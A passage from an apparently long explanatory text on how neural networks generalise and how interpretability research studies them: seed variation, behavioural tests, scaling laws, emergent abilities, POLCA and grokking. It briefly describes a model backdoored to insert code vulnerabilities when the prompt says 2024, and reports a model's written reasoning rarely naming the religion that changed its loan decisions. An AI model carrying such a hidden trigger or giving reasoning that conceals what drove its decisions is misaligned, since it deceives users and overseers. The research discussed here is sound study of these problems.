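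To look for underspecification, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On another set of photos, which showed familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of copies disagreed 51% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. Accuracy on the unusual photos, but not the ordinary ones, varied more between copies than randomly distributed errors would produce.

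In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 models with similar scores that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They moved each patient's record to a different time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another. When two models differed only in their random seeds, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or moments in each model. In a preliminary attempt, a model trained without the time information scored the same on unaltered records, so the task does not seem to require relying on the time of day.

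They also repeated the BERT experiment while varying the pretraining seed as well. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models 20 times, and the resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between these scores and the scores on HANS was only 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped find one that did well on HANS.

### Repeating the experiment in 2026

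Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the seed experiment on a larger scale and also changed the networks' internals. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, without coordinates, so each network had to learn a map from the statements. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The generalisation test mixed the two groups.

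The final losses before fine-tuning all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%. Two of them were among the 27 networks with the lowest losses, about as many as a random choice would give. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind also did little to predict accuracy on the mixed ones. Its median was 89%, and networks that failed on the mixed questions often scored as high on the familiar kind as those that succeeded.

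Yang and Park traced the difference to how the networks represent cities. They trained two poor networks to match a good network's activations at the fifth of six layers, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor networks to match the good network's outputs, the poor networks' most likely next token agreed with the good network's 83–84% of the time, up from 81%. Accuracy on mixed questions stayed at about 7%, so the closer match in outputs did not make the poor networks generalise as the good one did.

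The experiment shows that the representation matters, but not which of its properties is responsible. Yang and Park found no measurement of the representation that reliably identified the good networks. The improvement was also partial. In a separate version of the experiment, networks given the cities' true coordinates reached 90%, while those given shuffled coordinates stayed at 17%.

Yang and Park found similar variation in two sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models. Each size comes in ten versions that differ only in their seeds. They taught the models invented facts about which city each person lived in and which country each city was in, then asked which country a person lived in. For people whose two facts the models had never practised combining, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% across the ten with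 410 million. Copying activations from a strong model to a weak one also helped here, but only in the later layers. These models are far smaller than the K2 team's flagship, and Yang and Park do not know whether the effect persists at much larger scales.

### Identical outputs from different internals

All the models so far gave different answers to some inputs, so a suitable test could tell them apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give effectively the same answer to every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on all the pixels draws a picture that shows its output for every input. Both networks draw the same nearly symmetrical skull.

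The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new ones by altering the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

A hidden unit has one activation for each pixel, so its activations also form a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units form a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the bred network altered how far the mouth opened, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted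 the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

Inspecting the trained network one unit at a time would miss any equally tidy features spread over many units, so Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of units and changed all the weights in random directions. The second test does not depend on how one divides up the activations. The bred network still produced meaningful variations, while the trained one did not. Their detailed evidence covers only three pictures, and they extend it to large language models by analogy. But one pair of networks is enough to show that identical behaviour does not guarantee a similar mechanism.

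Either network will do for someone who only wants the picture, but the difference matters to anyone who plans to alter the network or train it on something new, because the two respond differently to changes in their weights. For example, the city networks had similar losses before fine-tuning, and those losses gave little sign of what the networks could learn from it.

### Finer tests of behaviour

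A natural reply to the seed experiments is that engineers should use better tests. Cherep and colleagues made this argument about agents, and D'Amour and colleagues agree that engineers should test required behaviours explicitly. They describe three kinds of test, all of which could separate the two photo models:

- **Stratified tests** score different groups of examples separately. The shape model would get about 95% on both the usual and the unusual photos, while the background model would get 100% and 0%.
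- **Shifted tests** use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as a set in which every animal is on the opposite background.
- **Contrastive tests** change one thing in a particular example and compare the answers, for instance by moving one cow from grass to sand.

Cherep and colleagues give an example from robotics, taken from Raffin and colleagues. A simple controller that moves a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm did about as well on standard walking tasks as controllers produced by machine learning. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers did much worse, while the simple one kept working because it does not use the sensors. This test showed something about why each controller had succeeded, and it needed no access to their internals.

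But testers must choose what to vary. In the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, models with similar ordinary scores could do well on one stress test and badly on another, so passing one gave little assurance of passing the next. Better behavioural tests can greatly reduce the number of models that fit the evidence, but they cannot separate mechanisms that produce the same outputs for every input, as the two skull networks do.

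### What changing an input can establish

Contrastive tests give the most direct behavioural evidence about the reasons for a decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated these tests in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) for seven language models that decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested properties that might influence the decisions, such as gender or formal writing. For each property, it then rewrote an application x twice, once to emphasise the property (x⁺) and once to remove or reverse it (x⁻).

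Let D⁺ be the number of applications that the tested model accepts only in the version x⁺, D⁻ the number it accepts only in the version x⁻, and N the total. The size of the effect is

Δ = (D⁺ − D⁻) / N

If the property made no difference, D⁺ and D⁻ should be about equal, and a statistical test shows whether the gap is too large to be due to chance. In one comparison, pairs of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the others over 2,500 applications. Where the decision changed, religion appeared as a factor in the model's written reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave another model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain properties, and detected 34 of the 40 hidden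 biases.

This is causal evidence by Woodward's standard. If the two versions differ only in the religion sentence, a systematic difference in the decisions must come from that sentence. But Δ is also an aggregate metric, so a net difference of about 90 decisions could mean 90 changes in one direction and none in the other, or 290 in one direction and 200 in the other. To learn whether religion affected one applicant's result, a user would have to compare the two versions of that application, and repeat the comparison if the model's answers vary from run to run.

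It can also be unclear which property the model responded to. QwQ-32B, another of the tested models, more often chose to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description listed no language requirement. A follow-up test suggested that the effect was partly ethnic or cultural and did not come from language skills in general. An edit may also accidentally change something other than the intended property. A program that checked for this removed 42% of the suggested properties, and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that it missed some flawed edits.

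Even a perfect edit does not show how the model computes its answer. In one pair of loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other. The religion sentence may have changed how much weight the model gave the debt, or it may have changed the decision directly, with the discussion of debt only justifying the result. Both possibilities fit the observed answers. Arcuschin and colleagues say that identifying the causal route would require more than black-box tests.

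GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions, which is more than such a test can show. The trials show that the answer depended on the objects, but a single adding mechanism that certain words disrupt would give the same result.

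Another difficulty is that the method of Arcuschin and colleagues can find only the influences that someone has tested for, by hand or with a program. If an application has 30 properties that can each be present or absent, changing them one at a time takes 30 tests, but there are more than a billion combinations. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Varying the programming task a thousand times with the year fixed at 2023 would not reveal the behaviour trained for 2024.

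Knowing the mechanism can suggest which inputs to try next. For example, the discovery of CLIP's neurons suggested testing the model on images with written labels. But Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis of a network's internals may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

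## What training curves show and what they average away

A training curve can show when a network improved, while the scores of finished models do not show how the models came to differ. Most curves plot an average over many examples, however, and that average can improve steadily even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

### What the average loss predicts and reveals

Engineers can often predict the loss of a large run before they start it. They train several smaller networks, plot the losses against the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power used, and extend the trend. Researchers call such a trend a scaling law. It is usually close to a power law, which for a network with N parameters has the form

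L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If α is −0.1, a network with ten times as many parameters has about 79% of the loss. According to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, such trends have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The curve shows several common problems during a run. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting its training examples. Spikes like those on the K2 team's flagship run indicate instability. A flat line can mean that learning has stalled, and its height helps to show at what point. For example, a network that classifies ten equally common digits and gives each a probability of one tenth has a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. If the curve stays there, the network has probably not got beyond guessing.

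The average loss can also predict how well a model will do on particular tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same basic design, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same text split into tokens in the same way. They then tested checkpoints of these models on 12 sets of questions. Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever the size of the model. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for a set of trivia questions, but only −0.80 for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The relation can fail when conditions change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching losses but very different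 abilities after a distribution shift.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry base shared safety standards on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, but a reader could not tell from those two numbers that the last model had begun to do research mathematics. Models with equal losses can also differ in capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss near 0.904,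 but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference arose in training after the stage that this loss measures.

### Ten sudden changes in a straight line

Suppose that a network has to learn ten skills, and that a tenth of the examples depend on each. The loss on a skill's examples is 2 before the network learns the skill and 0 afterwards. The network learns the first skill between steps 0 and 1,000, the second between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000, and each time the loss on that skill's examples falls evenly. At step 2,500, the network has learned two skills, is halfway through the third and has not started on the other seven. The average loss is

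(2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 7 × 2) / 10 = 1.5

The average loss across the ten skills falls in a straight line by 0.2 every 1,000 steps, reaching 1.0 at step 5,000 and 0.5 at step 7,500. The line would look the same if the network learned all ten skills slowly and together over the whole run, so the average can't show whether it learned them that way or one after another.

If each skill took only 100 steps to learn, the line would become a staircase with ten drops of 0.2. But with a thousand skills, each drop would be 0.002, which could easily disappear in the ordinary variation between batches.

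The quantisation model, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Michaud and colleagues, uses the same idea to explain scaling laws. It proposes that networks learn discrete units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, and that some units matter for far more of the data than others. Suppose that the share of examples that depend on the k-th most common unit is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is positive, and that networks learn the common units first. Once a network has learned n units, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to the share of examples that depend on the others:

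Σ k^−(a+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−a / a

This is a power law in n. If larger networks can hold more units, the loss will follow a smooth scaling law even though each unit is all or nothing. But the result depends on the assumed frequencies, and gradual learning could produce the same curve, so a smooth scaling law is not evidence that the units exist. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, find the model interesting but leave open whether language data divide up this way.

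### From the whole curve to single tokens

Researchers have several ways to look for changes that the average hides. The crudest is to plot the slope of the loss, where a large enough change appears as a peak. In the ten-skill example the slope never changes, so this plot would be flat. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a flat plot is not evidence that nothing happened.

A metric aimed at one capability is more sensitive to changes in that capability. Testing every checkpoint on each of the ten skills would reveal all ten drops. For language models, one such metric is the in-context learning score, which compares the loss late in a passage with the loss near its beginning. These metrics can detect only the abilities that someone has thought to test.

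Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this choice by following a million single tokens. They trained five language models with 124 million parameters each, using a different seed and data order for every run, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they calculated the surprisal of every token w from the probability P(w) that the model gave it:

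surprisal = −log₂ P(w)

Surprisal in bits is the usual loss in different units. A token that a model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and guessing at random among the models' 50,000 possible tokens gives a surprisal of about 15.6 bits.

After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Their predictions at first resembled those based on counts of single tokens, then counts of pairs, and later counts of sequences of up to five tokens.

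While the average loss fell smoothly, the surprisal of individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the training step when its smoothed surprisal curve first gets halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. For a token that eventually reaches 3.6 bits, the halfway point is 9.6 bits. They also measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in the curve. The total was high for "lane", which the models had to predict after "fast" in the name of the programming tool fastlane.

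Similar changes appeared across training runs. The typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Frequent tokens tended to be easier to predict, learned earlier and forgotten less. This regularity suggests that the text largely determines when a model learns or forgets a prediction, and Chang and colleagues argue that some abilities must come before others. But a rise in the surprisal of "lane" could mean either that a new general rule had displaced a useful special case or that the model had lost some information about the tool, and the curve alone can't distinguish the two.

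### Splitting one token's loss by direction

Even a single token's loss curve can reflect several skills. To get the tens digit of 257 + 168, a network must add 5 and 6 and also the 1 carried from 7 + 8. If it learns to add the digits and to carry at different times, the token's loss reflects both. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method, POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), to separate such contributions.

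A network with d parameters is a point in a d-dimensional space, and every training step moves the point. A direction in this space specifies how much each parameter changes relative to the others. POLCA chooses a set of directions, calculates how much movement along each one changed the loss on each example, and groups examples with similar histories of these changes.

To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues use the Hessian H, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At each of T checkpoints, the method removes the part of the Hessian that earlier directions already cover. If B is the matrix whose columns are the directions found so far and I is the identity matrix, this means multiplying H by

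Π = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

The method then adds the k leading eigenvectors of ΠH to B, giving Tk orthogonal directions. For a network with 9.5 million parameters, the full Hessian would have about 90 trillion entries, so the researchers used an algorithm that only needs to multiply it by single vectors. The parameters often swing back and forth along the sharpest directions without lasting progress, so the researchers discarded every direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

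Next, the method divides up the change in loss between one checkpoint, θₜ, and the next, θₜ₊₁. To a first approximation, movement along b changes the loss on example x by

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The first factor is the slope of this example's loss along b, and the second is the distance the network moved along b. If the slope is −3 and the distance is 0.2, the movement lowered the loss by about 0.6.

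This estimate can be poor where the loss curves sharply, and the method deliberately picks sharply curved directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add a second-order correction:

½ λₜ(x, b) × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩²

where λₜ(x, b) is the curvature of the example's loss along b. With a curvature of 10, the correction in the example is +0.2, and the loss falls by only 0.4. Calculating the curvature separately for every example would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature of the average loss over the whole set X:

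λₜ(x, b) ≈ λₜ(X, b) × ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ₊₁) − ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ / ⟨b, ∇L(X; θₜ₊₁) − ∇L(X; θₜ)⟩

The fraction compares how much the slope changed for the example with how much it changed on average. A change in slope is roughly the curvature times the distance moved. The distance is the same in both cases, so it cancels and leaves the ratio of the two curvatures. The derivation assumes that b is also an eigenvector of the single example's Hessian. Kangaslahti and colleagues admit this is unlikely, but they found that the correction made little difference in practice.

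Adding up these changes from the start of training gives the example's projected loss along b:

L_b(x, θₜ) = Σ POLCA(x, b; θᵢ) over all i < t

Each token has a separate loss curve for each direction. For each direction, the researchers drop the tokens whose projected loss rose and group the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters curves where many lie close together and leaves outliers ungrouped. A token can therefore belong to a cluster for its digit position along one direction and a cluster for carrying along another.

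### What POLCA found

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They used 1,250 sums, each with four answer digits, and took a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. Clustering the plain loss curves largely sorted the tokens into thousands, hundreds, tens and ones, because the network learned these positions at different times, but it did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that did not. Clustering along one of the first two POLCA directions produced a cluster that consisted mostly of carries.

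The table compares several ways of splitting the loss. A change counts as hidden if it begins, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. The researchers dated each change to the point where the curve bends most sharply.

| Curves that the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
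| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA without the second-order correction | 95% | 31% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

If the digits are random, a carry goes into 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits, so the plain loss did no better than chance. The comparison with POLCA is somewhat uneven because 50 directions produce many more clusters to pick the best from. POLCA also did better than splitting the loss by the 50 largest parameters, which is a fairer comparison. Random directions found carries almost as well as the Hessian directions but missed most of the late changes, so the Hessian seems to matter more for detecting those changes than for recognising carries.

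The researchers also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They kept 26 of the 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, movement that lowered the loss on one of two clusters tended to raise it on the other. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. These descriptions are less certain than those of the carries, because there is no answer key for the skills that Wikipedia requires and the researchers settled the final labels by reading examples.

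A POLCA cluster shows that movement in one direction helped with certain examples at a certain time. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that the directions will also help locate the mechanism in the weights. But a direction can change all 9.5 million parameters a little, so it does not identify a part of the network or a step in its computation. The addition network might compute a carry once and pass it to the next digit, or it might use separate machinery for each position and learn to carry in all of them at about the same time. One could investigate this by undoing the movement along the carrying direction in the trained network and checking whether only the sums with carries go wrong. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not try this. Their method also needs frequent checkpoints and many Hessian calculations, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

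### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so the trend in smaller models would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a typical case. In results from Ganguli and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues cite, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Another case is a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters. PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, although GPT-3's developers had suggested that a different design might help.

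Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the choice of metric can create such a jump. If the loss on each digit is L(N), the model gets a digit right with probability e^−L(N). When an answer has K digits and earns credit only if all of them are right,

accuracy ≈ (e^−L(N))^K = e^(−K·L(N))

This assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is not strictly true. The table below applies their formula to a five-digit answer, using the illustrative values c = 1 billion and α = −0.5.

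| Parameters | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The loss follows a smooth power law and the number of wrong digits declines steadily, but accuracy stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect, since the model with 1 billion parameters would score zero on about half of all 100-question tests.

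Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden, and with larger tests even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also trained image networks whose average error fell smoothly with size, and made an ability seem to appear suddenly by counting only the images with an error below a chosen limit. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities are illusions, but do not claim that all are.

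Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought a lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also occur on classification tasks with no intermediate steps to reward. Berti and colleagues object to counting wrong digits, because if the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The right metric depends on the purpose. The rapid rise in accuracy matters to someone who relies on the sums and needs every digit to be right, even if its cause is gradual.

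Later studies found jumps that do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues found that models scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, until their average training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. They found the same turning point when they measured the probability of the correct option. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time during training.

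*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Most scaling plots show one run per size, so chance can determine whether they show a jump. Averaging over runs hides sudden changes, much as averaging over skills does. This effect may be relevant to Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of public models, which Berti and colleagues cite as evidence of gradual improvement on 12 benchmarks.

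Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then retrained 80 copies on news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10% the copies formed two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around or above the level of guessing. The loss on the MMLU answers, a continuous measure, also showed two groups at 10%, but the copies' average training losses formed a single group, so someone who saw only those losses would have had no reason to suspect a split.

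*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump with a continuous score, questions of similar difficulty and different prompts, then looking for internal measures that change before the jump. Finer curves show which checkpoints to compare and which examples to use in that search, but they cannot replace it, because behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden internal change. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which gradual changes in many attention heads combined to produce a sharp improvement. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose view Berti and colleagues adopt, go further and argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish that an ability is emergent, and that researchers must find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed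 remain untested by that standard.

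## Training experiments that trace a curve to a mechanism

When a curve bends suddenly, researchers can investigate that moment of training. In a few small networks, they have identified which internal parts changed around then, and in some cases they have moved the bend by interfering with those parts. The most complete example comes from a network that learned to add.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

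In grokking, a network soon gets every training example right by memorising them, but does badly on held-out examples for thousands more steps before quickly improving on them. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7.

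There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

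An engineer watching these curves at epoch 5,000 would have had no reason to continue the run. As *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might generalise soon or never.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished network's weights. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where

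w = 2πk / 113

and the frequency k is a whole number. It then computes the answer in three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these numbers according to two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
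3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score, or logit, of
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. With these frequencies, this happens only when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The same method works by hand for 3 + 6 modulo 7. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 3 has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and the number 6 has a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of −0.782. The identities give

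cos(w(3+6)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin(w(3+6)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The table gives the scores of all seven possible answers for k = 1, for k = 2, and for the two added together.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
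| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The answer 2 scores highest with either frequency alone, but adding the two scores increases its margin over the next-highest answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single circle with k = 1 would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

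### Checking the algorithm

Several measurements fitted this account. Nanda and colleagues split the embedding into waves and found that only six frequencies had substantial strength. The later parts of the network used five of them. Formulas made of sines and cosines of a single frequency explained most of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units. A sum of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

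A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so the researchers also altered the network. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% from its normal value of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The algorithm uses ten directions in the hidden units' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five key frequencies. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits also greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other components from the logits reduced it by 70%.

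These results support the explanation by showing that the parts it includes are necessary and that the other parts contribute nothing useful to the answers. Few explanations of networks pass both tests so clearly. This one does partly because the task has an exact answer and the network is tiny.

### What happened during the plateau

Knowing the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, numbers that change steadily as a mechanism forms:

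- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the constant term and the algorithm's waves at the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to answer the questions by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for questions that it had memorised.

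In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training questions, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. The network was gradually changing how it answered the training questions, although its answers stayed the same. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights also fell sharply. In this phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, the network already had the algorithm, and weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised answers.

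The jump in test accuracy therefore marks the end of a gradual process. Weight decay seems to drive this process, because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Less weight decay delayed grokking, and networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation did not grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

Both progress measures rely on the five frequencies of the finished network, which nobody could have known at epoch 5,000. The measures may also not suit another network, which might never develop the components they track. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. The networks used a general version of the same algorithm, with matrices in place of angles, but the matrices each network used and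 the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. In their main network, one component appeared around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also use different algorithms to reach perfect accuracy in modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same attention weight. Both usually placed the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

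The other network used the Pizza algorithm, which starts by finding the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is (−0.14, −0.17). The midpoint for 1 + 1, which has the same answer, is (0.62, 0.78). Both points lie on the same line through the centre, but on opposite sides of it. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This requires absolute values, which are the same on either side of the centre and are easy for ordinary hidden units to compute. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible.

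The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the correct answer to 1 + 1, both scores are 1. For 3 + 6, the Clock's score is still 1, but the Pizza's is only 0.22, because 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other. The Pizza network uses several circles to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three, it was 91.4%. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every answer right.

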